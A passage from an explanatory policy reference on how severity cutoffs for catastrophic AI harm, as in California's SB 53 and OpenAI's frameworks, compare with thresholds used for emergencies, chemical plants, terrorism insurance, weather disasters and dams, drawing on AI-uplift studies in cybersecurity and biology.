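Adding AI made the estimates even less certain. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about the chance that a step would succeed, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the AI model became more capable. One expert gave a figure for attackers with AI that was only a third of the starting figure without it, perhaps because the expert had overlooked the starting figure. The human experts also expected AI to increase the total loss far more than the simulated experts did, by more than ten times as much in some comparisons. For two of the other attacks, the simulated experts' answers implied that the AI of late 2025 would reduce the harm.

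In the human experts' results, a few very bad outcomes pulled the average loss above at least three-quarters of the simulated outcomes. Someone who reads only the average therefore learns little about a typical year.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet. Even if the numbers were perfect, they wouldn't show whether a harm crosses a severity cutoff, because they give the expected loss per year, not the chance that one attack costs more than $1 billion. The researchers acknowledge that decision-makers may prefer that probability, and that people find it hard to estimate extreme events by intuition. They count only money, so their results can't be compared with a limit of 50 people killed or injured.

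The attack that the human experts studied is also a poor test of the cutoff. The gangs want ransoms of about $100,000 on average, so reaching $1 billion would take 10,000 payments. A better test would be another of the nine attacks, in which state-backed hackers cut off power to about a million customers of a large electricity company and aim to cause billions of dollars in losses. However, all the estimates of how AI would change that attack came from the simulated experts.

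AI can raise an attacker's chance of success, allow more attacks, or bring larger and better-defended targets within reach. Murray and colleagues call the last of these "target uplift", and it matters most for a severity cutoff because it changes the size of each harm. It is also the one they have no simple equation for. They found no clear sign of it for ransomware. For electricity companies the signs were mixed. The number of attackers choosing large companies grew faster than the number choosing small ones, but successful attacks on large companies grew more slowly.

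### What 153 novices did in a laboratory

In biology, researchers have measured one link in the chain directly. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks, both groups worked without instruction on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus doesn't cause any known disease, and the AI models ran without their usual safety filters.

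Participants completed the core sequence if they grew human cells, assembled the right pieces of DNA and produced the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

This is only weak evidence that AI didn't help, because so few people in either group succeeded. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that about 19% would succeed without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

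Other results suggest that AI helped somewhat. The group with AI was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, and finished the cell-growing task about six days sooner. In that task, 69% of the group with AI succeeded, compared with 55% of the group without it, a difference that narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. In an analysis added afterwards, the researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

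The AI of mid-2025 probably gave novices modest help, though exactly how much is uncertain. Participants had trouble getting accurate answers about DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model. Later AI models may well help more, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

Even a much larger trial couldn't show whether a harm would kill 5 people or 50, because the measurements end when a sample passes a laboratory check. The researchers supplied the equipment and materials, simplified some of the work and didn't require anyone to join the tasks into one project. A real attacker would have to get the supplies, do the work in full and join the tasks together. The number of deaths would then depend on the pathogen, how the attacker released it and how quickly doctors responded.

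A ratio of success rates also applies equally to small and large attacks. Suppose that, without AI, novices would carry out ten attacks that kill 5 people each and one that kills 50. If AI makes success 1.4 times as likely, the expected numbers of attacks rise to 14 and 1.4. The trial can help estimate that ratio, but not how many attacks of each size there would be without AI.

OpenAI's High threshold for biology and chemistry has the same limitation. A model reaches it by giving novices meaningful help to create *known* threats. Known agents killed 5 people in the 2001 anthrax letters and 13 in the Tokyo sarin attack, but a known agent could also kill thousands. A model reaching High therefore doesn't show whether an attack would cross California's cutoff.

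A forecaster can consider the attacker's choices as well as the laboratory work, but forecasts can be badly wrong even about the laboratory work alone. In a companion study to the trial, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of participants would complete the core sequence without AI and 27% with it. Both figures were far too high. Deaths would be much harder to forecast than the results of a few months in one laboratory, which the researchers could check.

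### How much does the exact cutoff matter?

The answer depends on how quickly large disasters become rarer as they grow. Losses from cyberattacks are probably heavy-tailed, which means that a few events are vastly larger than the rest and may account for much of the total harm. A common formula for such losses is

$$\Pr(X > x) = \left(\frac{m}{x}\right)^{a}$$

where $X$ is the loss from one event, $m$ is the smallest loss that the formula covers, and $a$ controls how quickly larger losses become rare. If $a$ is 1, a loss ten times as large is ten times as rare. A smaller $a$ makes huge losses more common.

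The table applies the formula to 1,000 attacks that each cost more than $10 million. The last column leaves out anything above $1 trillion, because for values of $a$ up to 1 the formula would otherwise give an infinite average loss. These figures are only an illustration, and the values of $a$ aren't estimates for attacks that involve AI.

| Value of *a* | Attacks above $500 million | Attacks above $1 billion | Attacks above $200 billion | Share of all losses from attacks above $1 billion |
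|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 65 | 40 | 1 | 90% |
| 1 | 20 | 10 | 0.05 | 60% |
| 1.5 | 3 | 1 | 0.0004 | 10% |

When $a$ is 1, raising the cutoff from the $500 million in SB 1047 to the $1 billion in SB 53 halves the number of attacks that count. Raising it to $200 billion, the lowest reading of OpenAI's figure, divides the number by another 200. On those assumptions, one in every 20,000 such attacks would be expected to be large enough for OpenAI's definition.

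But the value of $a$ can matter more than the choice between $500 million and $1 billion. With a cutoff of $1 billion, the number of attacks that count falls from 40 to 1 as $a$ rises from 0.7 to 1.5. An analyst with few past attacks to study would struggle to tell these values apart. If the true value were 1, the standard method applied to 20 attacks could estimate $a$ as anything from about 0.6 to 1.4. Records from before attackers had capable AI might also be a poor guide to attacks afterwards.

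The last column shows how much sub-threshold harm can matter. If $a$ is 0.7, a law that covers only attacks above $1 billion misses 96% of the attacks but covers 90% of the losses, which is a good reason to concentrate on the largest. If $a$ is 1.5, the same law misses 90% of the losses. The argument for giving the most severe risks most of the attention therefore depends partly on $a$, a fact about the size of disasters that capability tests don't measure.

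### What developers publish about severity

A system card, the technical document a developer publishes with a new model, usually reports test scores and the capability level the model has reached. *Path to Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of 1 September 2026, likewise bases Astra's Critical rating in cybersecurity on what the model can do, not on expected deaths or dollar losses.

In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI says it estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The framework doesn't include those estimates or describe their form, so they could be dollar ranges or words such as "high" and "low". OpenAI expresses risk through its capability tiers "where appropriate and practicable".

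The company treats some of its tests as able to show that a model hasn't reached a new capability threshold, but not that it has. It has sometimes assumed that a model was over a threshold because it couldn't rule that out. It also promises "appropriate safety margins" when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, but doesn't specify their size. A company can fairly easily leave a margin for capability by acting when a model's score is still a little below the threshold. A margin for severity is harder to define when a team can't tell whether an attack would cost $300 million or $3 billion.

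One capability level comes with a rough number of deaths. In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI warns that a model at the Critical level in biology could spread the ability to create a new threat that "could cause millions of deaths". The warning doesn't include a probability, but millions of deaths would be far above every cutoff in use.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, but it doesn't require them to state the results in deaths or dollars. If a company reports that its model poses no catastrophic risk from cyberattacks, readers may not be able to tell whether the company thought the damage would stay below $1 billion, the chance was too small to be "material", or the model would give attackers too little help. Readers would need different evidence to check each of these claims.

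Murray and colleagues argue that publishing numbers, even very uncertain ones, lets experts pinpoint where they disagree. For example, a reader who doubts their figure of 40% for the share of the gangs that both lock and steal data can change it and see how much the total moves. Readers can't do this if they are given only a statement that the risk is acceptable.

One reasonable argument against publishing such figures is that a precise-looking estimate of 0.03 deaths a year could give people false confidence. Another is that a company under pressure to release a model could adjust a few assumptions until the total looked acceptable. Publishing the assumptions and ranges along with the total would reduce both problems, though some details about weapons would have to stay confidential.

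### Is the cutoff only meant to sort dangers?

A defender of severity cutoffs could reply that tests shouldn't be expected to show whether a harm would cross the cutoff. On this view, the cutoff helps a company decide which dangers to study, and the company then tests its models for the relevant capabilities. OpenAI's criteria for its Tracked Categories fit this description. OpenAI requires only a "plausible threat model" that would create severe harm, and it requires that the model's capabilities be measurable, not the number of victims.

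This defence is good where the possible harms are either enormous or small. A team doesn't need a forecast to see that an engineered pandemic could kill more than 50 people, or more than 5,000, or that one deepfake call to one employee is very unlikely to cost $1 billion. Any sensible cutoff would sort these two dangers the same way, so its exact value hardly matters.

The defence is weaker for cyberattacks on large organisations, because the same kind of attack can cause harm on either side of the line. In one scenario that Murray and colleagues studied, gangs demand ransoms of about $1 million, a thousandth of California's cutoff, from large companies. The ransomware attack on Change Healthcare, also a large company, cost its owner about $3.1 billion. A team will leave this danger out if it sorts by typical harm, but include it if it sorts by the worst known case.

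To choose between them, the team needs to know how likely the worst cases must be before they count. If $a$ were 1 in the earlier formula, one in every hundred attacks above $10 million would also exceed $1 billion. Neither SB 53's phrase "foreseeable and material" nor OpenAI's word "plausible" specifies whether one in a hundred is enough.

A severity cutoff can separate dangers above it from those below it without a precise measurement of the harm, but only if the rule also states how probable the harm must be. Otherwise, a company can exclude a danger by describing an ordinary case, and its tests won't reveal the mistake because they don't measure how much damage an attack would do.

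## How do other fields draw such lines, and would their methods suit AI?

Emergency planners, factory inspectors, insurers and dam engineers also decide how much harm justifies special treatment. Some grade disasters on a scale, and some set a very low threshold for reporting. Others use a monetary trigger, or a curve that permits fewer accidents the more people they would kill. Monetary triggers are closest to SB 53's single cutoff, and they have produced some of the same problems.

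### Britain's five levels of harm

The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) describes the most serious emergencies that could affect the country, for the people who plan for them. Officials score the impact of each one from 1 to 5. These scoring bands come from the *National Risk Register* (2025), and the 2023 edition used the same ones.

| Level | Deaths | Casualties | Economic cost |
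|---|---|---|---|
| 1, minor | 1–8 | 1–18 | Millions of pounds |
| 2, limited | 9–40 | 17–80 | Tens of millions |
| 3, moderate | 41–200 | 81–400 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4, significant | 201–1,000 | 400–2,000 | Billions |
| 5, catastrophic | More than 1,000 | More than 2,000 | Tens of billions |

(The small overlaps between casualty bands are in the original.)

Harm that just meets California's definition of catastrophic would mostly rate as moderate, or level 3, on Britain's scale. Fifty-one deaths would be level 3, as would $1 billion (roughly £750 million) of damage. An incident that seriously injured 51 people but killed nobody would have a casualty score of only 2. OpenAI's "thousands" of deaths match Britain's top level much better, but its "hundreds of billions" of dollars exceed any figure on the scale.

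The Cabinet Office drew up the scales with other departments and agencies, according to a method paper published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024). It designed them to broadly match the government's planning assumptions, which are estimates of the consequences emergency services should be ready for. That is a more practical basis than anyone has published for California's cutoff of 50, though the paper doesn't explain why the lowest band stops at 8 deaths rather than 10.

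The government still plans for emergencies that score low. The worst and most likely risks may get their own plans, while for limited and moderate ones, planners prepare for consequences that many emergencies share, such as a surge of hospital patients. To enter the register, an accident or natural hazard must broadly have at least a one in 100,000 chance of happening in the next year. Officials keep risks that don't qualify on a list for future review.

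Britain's register also scores only single incidents. The older method paper had officials describe "chronic risks", such as human trafficking, as an increase over a fixed period. The government dropped chronic risks from the assessment in 2022, which removed organised crime from the register even though it costs the UK at least £37 billion a year, according to the UK government's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023). A single event that cost as much would be in the top band.

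Unlike SB 53, the UK system has a separate process for chronic risks, and the 2025 edition lists fraud and AI among them. Officials assess these risks separately because the usual estimates of probability and impact work less well for slow, widespread harm. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains that officials who assess an emergency must also consider how chronic risks could make it worse.

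Applying a scale like this to AI would take fairly little extra work, because a developer that has to decide whether an attack could cause more than $1 billion of damage has already done most of the analysis needed to choose a band. If its estimate ran from $30 million to $3 billion, it could report levels 2 to 4, which would give a regulator more information than a statement that the risk wasn't catastrophic.

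The scores can be badly wrong, though. The 2025 edition gave a failure of water infrastructure an overall impact score of 1. The 2026 edition gives it a 5, although no British city lost its water in the meantime. Officials had done further analysis and found much greater effects on essential services than they had expected. If an experienced government can move a familiar danger from the bottom of the scale to the top in a year, AI developers will probably make errors of similar size.

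### One death at a chemical plant

European rules on industrial accidents start from a much lower number. The law is usually called Seveso III, after the Italian town where a chemical plant released a cloud of dioxin in 1976. It defines a major accident as one that leads to "serious danger to human health or the environment", without a minimum number of victims. An annex to the European Union's *Directive 2012/18/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012) then lists the consequences that oblige a country to notify the European Commission. Any one of them is enough, including:

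- one death
- six people injured on the site, or one person outside it, who spend at least 24 hours in hospital
- €2 million of damage on the site, or €500,000 outside it
- an interruption of more than two hours to drinking water, electricity, gas or telephones that adds up to at least 1,000 person-hours

The last amount is tiny by SB 53's standards. If 400 people lost their water for two and a half hours, the country would have to notify the Commission.

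Under one criterion, a country must report an accidental release of at least 5% of the quantity that puts a site in the directive's stricter tier, even if the release causes no harm. For chlorine, that quantity is 25 tonnes, so a leak of 1.25 tonnes counts. Countries should also report a "near miss" that falls below all these limits if it is of particular technical interest for preventing accidents.

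EU legislators took most of these figures from the previous directive, of 1996, and the annex doesn't justify any of them. Low figures are easier to defend for a duty to notify than for a duty to stop production, because notifications are meant to help other plants avoid the same accident. If an inspector reports an accident that turns out to be trivial, the result is some paperwork.

The number of reports has stayed manageable. The directive covered about 11,000 sites in 2022, and the database for 2019 to 2022 contained 62 major accidents, 24 near misses and one other event, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025). Thirty-five of them reached the €2 million threshold for on-site damage. The 87 events killed 40 people in total, fewer than a single incident would have to kill to meet SB 53's casualty threshold if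 it caused no serious injuries.

These statistics have weaknesses. Publication usually takes six months to two years, which may be why only six major accidents appear for 2022. The European Commission also gives a rate of 22 major accidents a year, but that seems to include the near misses. Without them, the rate is about 15 or 16. The European Environment Agency took over the database in January 2026.

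Seveso's criterion for leaks would suit AI well. Stolen model weights resemble escaped chlorine, because the owner can no longer control the danger, whether or not it has hurt anyone yet. California requires a report of such a theft only after a death or bodily injury. The European rule for near misses would also have suited the attack on Hugging Face, which hurt nobody but was clearly of technical interest to every other developer.

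The comparison with industrial plants is limited because a developer may never learn what a customer did with its model, whereas a plant manager can see a fire and inspectors know where the plant is. Low reporting criteria would therefore produce more information about escapes, thefts and failed controls than about fraud.

### A sum of money as a trigger

American terrorism insurance has one of the sharpest severity cutoffs. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers began to withdraw cover for terrorism, and in 2002 Congress created a program under which the federal government shares their losses. The Treasury can't certify an attack as an act of terrorism under the program unless insured property and casualty losses exceed $5 million. Even then, the government pays nothing unless certified attacks cause more than $200 million of insured losses in a calendar year. Above that threshold,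 it pays 80% of each insurer's losses beyond a deductible of 20% of the insurer's relevant premiums from the year before.

Suppose one insurer, with $100 million of premiums, covers everything an attack destroys. If the loss is $199 million, the insurer pays all of it. If the loss is $201 million, the insurer pays its $20 million deductible and a fifth of the remaining $181 million. That totals about $56 million, which is $143 million less than it would pay for the smaller loss.

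Congress set the trigger to decide who pays. It raised the trigger from $50 million in 2006 to $100 million in 2007, and then in yearly steps to $200 million in 2020, so that private insurers would carry more of the risk. The figure is based on how much loss Congress thought the insurance market could absorb, and has little to do with how bad an attack must be to count as a catastrophe. The Boston Marathon bombing in 2013 killed three people and injured more than 260, but the Treasury never certified it, and its insured property and casualty losses seem to have stayed below $5 million.

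Since 2015 the $200 million trigger has applied to the year's certified attacks combined, while the $5 million minimum still applies to each one. A similar rule would be useful for AI because it would exclude minor events, however many there were, but let several substantial ones count together. California could have used it to add up the five railway attacks from the earlier example, which cost $1.5 billion over one summer. The rule would still exclude thefts of $4 million each by 300 separate gangs, unless legislators set a lower minimum.

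A second American money trigger is set at $1 billion, the same amount as in SB 53. For decades the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) listed weather disasters that had cost the United States at least that much. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, cites NOAA's counts of 14 such disasters in 2018 and 27 in 2024. NOAA stopped updating the list in 2025, and Climate Central, a non-profit research group, revived it later that year.

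The $1 billion cutoff seems to be just a round number, which matters less here because no payment or legal duty depends directly on it. But counting only the events above a cutoff can mislead, since thirty storms costing $990 million each would do nearly $30 billion of damage and none would make the list.

NOAA adjusted its list for consumer price inflation, which SB 53 doesn't do. A billion dollars in 2024 had the same buying power as about $260 million in 1980, so a storm that did $300 million of damage in 1980 is on the list. Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist, argued in a 2024 paper that this adjustment isn't enough, because there is now much more property for a storm to hit. He also criticised NOAA for not publishing enough of its data and methods for others to check the estimates.

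The American economy has roughly tripled since 1980, after inflation. If property on a stretch of coast grew at the same rate, a storm that would have cost $350 million in 1980, at today's prices, would now cost about $1.05 billion and join the list, with no change in the weather. NOAA acknowledged that growth in exposed property partly explained the rising count, and presented the list as a record of costs. That is a fair defence of the list, but a weaker defence of using the count as evidence about the climate.

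A fixed cutoff for AI harm has the same problem. As more of the economy depends on the same software, an attack of a given sophistication will do more damage, so more attacks would pass a $1 billion cutoff even if models and attackers stayed the same. This may be acceptable for a safety law, since the larger losses are real, but a rising count would not be proof that models have become more dangerous.

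### Curves for dams and chemical plants

Engineers who work on dams and chemical plants usually avoid a single severity line. They ask how likely an accident is as well as how many people it would kill, and accept a lower probability as the number of deaths rises. On a chart this gives a downward curve, called an F-N curve because it plots the frequency, $F$, of accidents that kill $N$ or more people. A typical limit has the form

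$$F(N) \le \frac{C}{N^{s}}$$

where $C$ is the highest yearly chance allowed for an accident with at least one death, and $s$ controls how quickly the limit tightens. If $s$ is 1, an accident with ten times as many deaths must be ten times less likely. If $s$ is 2, it must be a hundred times less likely.

In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, proposed that an accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable if its chance is greater than one in 5,000 a year. California happens to use the number 50 too. The regulator derived its limit from Canvey Island, a cluster of oil, gas and chemical installations on the Thames. The authorities had let the plants continue after long investigations and safety improvements, and the regulator took the remaining risk as roughly the most that society would tolerate.

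The US Bureau of Reclamation, which owns large dams in the western states, uses a guideline of 0.001 expected deaths a year for each dam. That is close to a curve with $C$ at 0.001 and $s$ at 1. The bureau also has a guideline of one in 10,000 for a dam's yearly chance of failure, however few people live downstream.

The Dutch government long used a stricter curve for chemical plants, with $s$ at 2. The curve started from a chance of one in 100,000 a year for an accident with ten deaths. The extra strictness for larger accidents reflected a view that one accident with 100 deaths is worse for society than ten accidents with ten deaths each.

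| Deaths | British reference point, extended with *s* = 1 | US dam guideline | Dutch curve for chemical plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 or more | 1 in 1,200 a year | 1 in 12,000 | 1 in 144,000 |
| 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 2.5 million |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 billion |

(The British regulator gave only the figure for 50 deaths. The others in that column extend it with the formula.)

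On these curves, the allowed probability falls gradually as the number of deaths rises. Under the dam guideline, it is one in 49,000 for 49 deaths and one in 50,000 for 50, a difference of about 2%. A dam owner must still reduce risk that is already under the limit, usually until further improvements would cost far more than they are worth.

The table also shows how much the choice of curve matters. For 50 deaths, the British limit is 500 times looser than the Dutch one. Both limits have documented reasons, but those reasons start from different premises.

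Andrew Evans and Neville Verlander raised a more technical objection in 1997. A plant can exceed the limit at one point on the curve and still have fewer expected deaths than a plant that stays within it everywhere. They argued that judging safety this way can lead to inconsistent decisions, and preferred a single measure of total expected harm that can give large accidents extra weight.

Regulators would also have to decide what a limit for AI should apply to. Engineers apply these curves to a single dam or plant. If regulators allowed each frontier model a one in 50,000 yearly chance of an accident with 50 deaths, and companies were running 100 such models, the chance that at least one caused such an accident would be about one in 500 a year. Each model might also expose many more people to harm than any dam does.

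Dam engineers also have records of real failures, although they too rely on expert judgement for very rare events. AI developers have far less evidence, and a probability estimated for last year's model may be useless for this year's.

### What researchers have proposed for AI

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung's 2024 proposal for risk thresholds follows this tradition of combining severity with probability. They suggest that whoever sets a threshold should weigh the possible harm against the system's benefits and the cost of making it safer. They leave the values of $X$ and $Y$ open, so someone still has to make the kind of decision that the Canvey Island regulators made. A limit borrowed from dams might be a starting point, but dams supply water and electricity to people nearby, who may accept some risk in return. People killed in an AI-assisted attack may not have benefited from the model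 at all.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from UC Berkeley, also pairs the likelihood of an outcome with its severity. It advises companies to leave a margin of safety and to add qualitative judgement where numerical estimates are unreliable. Its list of risks is unusually wide, including discrimination and socioeconomic disruption as well as weapons and cyberattacks. The first two rarely kill 50 people in one event, so a company that followed the recommendations would have to study dangers that SB 53 leaves out.

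A narrower list would be easier to enforce, because it is hard to see how one company could estimate its share of something like mass unemployment, or how an auditor would check the estimate.

In *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024), the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, proposed definitions for several levels of harm, without numerical cutoffs. An "AI incident" includes any injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of rights or harm to property that an AI system directly or indirectly leads to. It becomes a "serious AI incident" if somebody dies or the harm is otherwise serious. An "AI disaster" is a serious incident that disrupts a community or society so badly that the disruption may test or exceed its ability to cope using its own resources. An "AI hazard" is an event that could plausibly have led to an incident.

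Whether an event counts as a disaster depends on who suffers it. An attack on a waterworks that made 2,000 people ill could easily overwhelm a town of 5,000 and count as a disaster, while the same number of patients spread across London might not. This approach suits attacks on local infrastructure better than a fixed number of casualties does. But it would be a poor basis for a developer's duties before release, because the developer can't know which town an attacker will choose.

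The OECD's definition also covers a "series of events", so losses from a long fraud campaign could be added together. The paper defines terms but imposes no duties, so nobody has yet had to argue over which events belong to the same series.

The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI moves a little further towards graded rules. Companies that sign it must define tiers of systemic risk, mainly by what a model can do, and may add estimates of risk. They must also explain which level of risk they consider acceptable. The code sets no common limit, so two signatories can set different limits and both comply.

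### One railway attack under several rules

In one version of the railway attack from the beginning of this reference, the collision kills 12 people, seriously injures nobody and costs $300 million. SB 53 excludes this attack because the harm falls below the act's cutoffs and happens through a pathway the act doesn't cover. A developer that foresaw exactly this attack would therefore have no duty under the act to assess it.

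On Britain's scale the deaths score 2 and the cost scores 3. The government now gives most weight to the most severe consequences, so the attack would probably be rated moderate overall. It might have been rated lower under the 2015 edition of the UK government's *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies*, which averaged five scores. If the attack had scored 2 for deaths, 0 for injuries, 2 for disruption, 3 for economic harm and 3 for psychological effects, the average would have been 2, or limited. The method of combining scores can therefore move an event by a whole level.

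A moderate rating would put the railway attack beside some dangers that the British government already takes seriously. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that the 2026 edition gives the same rating to a cyberattack on water infrastructure. But the rating only guides planning, and it would affect developers only if a legislature attached duties to the levels, such as a report at level 2, an assessment before release at level 3, and a halt to development at level 5.

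Applying a probability-based threshold requires an estimate of how likely the attack is. Suppose a developer believes its model would raise the yearly chance of such a collision from one in 20,000 to one in 5,000. The higher chance exceeds the dam guideline of one in 12,000 for 12 deaths and the Dutch limit of one in 144,000, but stays within the extended British limit of one in 1,200. In Koessler and colleagues' terms, the result depends on whether $Y$ is smaller than the increase of 0.015 percentage points.

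The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of nine, the typical error in the earlier example with four uncertain inputs. The true chance would then be anywhere between about one in 560 and one in 45,000. The dam guideline and the British limit both fall in that range, so the developer couldn't be confident whether the risk was within either one. The risk would exceed the Dutch limit anywhere in the range. The $300 million doesn't affect these calculations, because the curves count only deaths.

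| Rule applied to the attack | Result | What would follow |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Excluded, on amount and pathway | No duty to assess this danger |
| British scale | Probably level 3, moderate | Mostly generic emergency planning |
| Seveso-style reporting criteria | Met by a single death | A report to the authorities |
| Trigger of the US terrorism program | Met if more than $200 million is insured and the Treasury certifies the attack | The government shares insurers' losses |
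| OECD terms | Serious AI incident | Nothing, since the terms carry no duties |
| US dam guideline | Exceeded at the developer's estimate, but uncertain | Stronger reasons to reduce the risk |

The methods differ even more when attacks are frequent. If the model made such a collision likely every week, attacks would kill 624 people a year, and SB 53 would still exclude each collision. On Britain's chart, the attack would move to the highest level of likelihood, but its impact would stay the same. The risk would exceed a probability-based limit thousands of times over.

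### The argument over a single high bar

Supporters of a single high bar can cite OpenAI's argument that it leaves a safety team more time for the worst dangers. Critics can answer that a scale with several levels doesn't require treating every risk equally. Britain's 2026 risk register, for example, sorts 95 risks into five levels of impact, and planners still know that a pandemic matters more than an outbreak of plant disease.

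The supporters reasonably reply that Britain divides those risks among many departments, while a developer may have one team, and that listing a risk on the register doesn't delay anyone's product. A high bar makes sense for a procedure as demanding as OpenAI's, which can delay a release, but it makes less sense for a duty to write a few pages about a danger the team has already tested for.

The argument from light regulation is similar. Lower cutoffs mean more dangers to assess, which would be hardest for smaller companies, though SB 53's revenue threshold already exempts them from its main duties. The companies above it have the resources to describe a few more dangers. Supporters of light regulation could still worry that each extra assessment brings another chance of a fine for a misleading statement, which might make companies write less and more vaguely.

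Much of the uncertainty about the scope of SB 53 comes from the terms "serious injury", "incident" and "materially contribute", and having one level of harm instead of five does not make them clearer. More levels would create more boundaries to dispute, though each dispute would matter less if the duties increased gradually.

Supporters add that other laws deal with smaller harms. The earlier objection, that criminal law punishes the gang after the harm, applies less to civil lawsuits, because a company that expects to be sued has a reason to be careful beforehand. But the deterrent is weak when victims can't prove that a model contributed to the harm, and Illinois's SB 3444 would weaken it further for the largest harms.

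Critics of a single cutoff object that one more victim turns an ordinary tragedy into a catastrophe. Any legal limit has this effect to some degree, and how much it matters depends on what happens at the line. Crossing $200 million can be worth over $100 million to an insurer, so the insurer would have a strong reason to argue about the last few claims. For a developer under SB 53, the line mainly affects which dangers to assess in advance, when nobody can predict whether an incident would cause 50 casualties or 51. Abruptness is therefore a minor flaw in that law. A larger one is that whole types of harm, such as attacks on small hospitals, can stay below the line permanently.

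The objection about missed warnings is harder to dismiss. A small accident can reveal a fault that would later cause a large one, which is why Seveso's criteria are low. Supporters of a high cutoff can accept this, since a law can set a much lower cutoff for reports than for expensive precautions. European chemical law already bases a site's precautions on how much dangerous material it holds, but requires a notification after a single death. California already has separate reporting triggers, and lowering them would meet most of this objection without changing the cutoffs of 50 people and $1 billion.

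Finally, critics say a single cutoff is falsely precise, because "50" looks exact while the forecasts behind an assessment may be wrong by a factor of ten. Supporters can fairly answer that the alternatives need more numbers. A five-level scale has four borders, and an F-N curve requires a probability for every number of deaths. The jump in Britain's score for water failures, from 1 to 5, also gives some reason to doubt finer grading. But British officials had published the old score, so anyone could see that it had changed and by how much. If a developer decides that a harm is below a single cutoff and leaves it out of its assessment, there may be no published estimate to correct.
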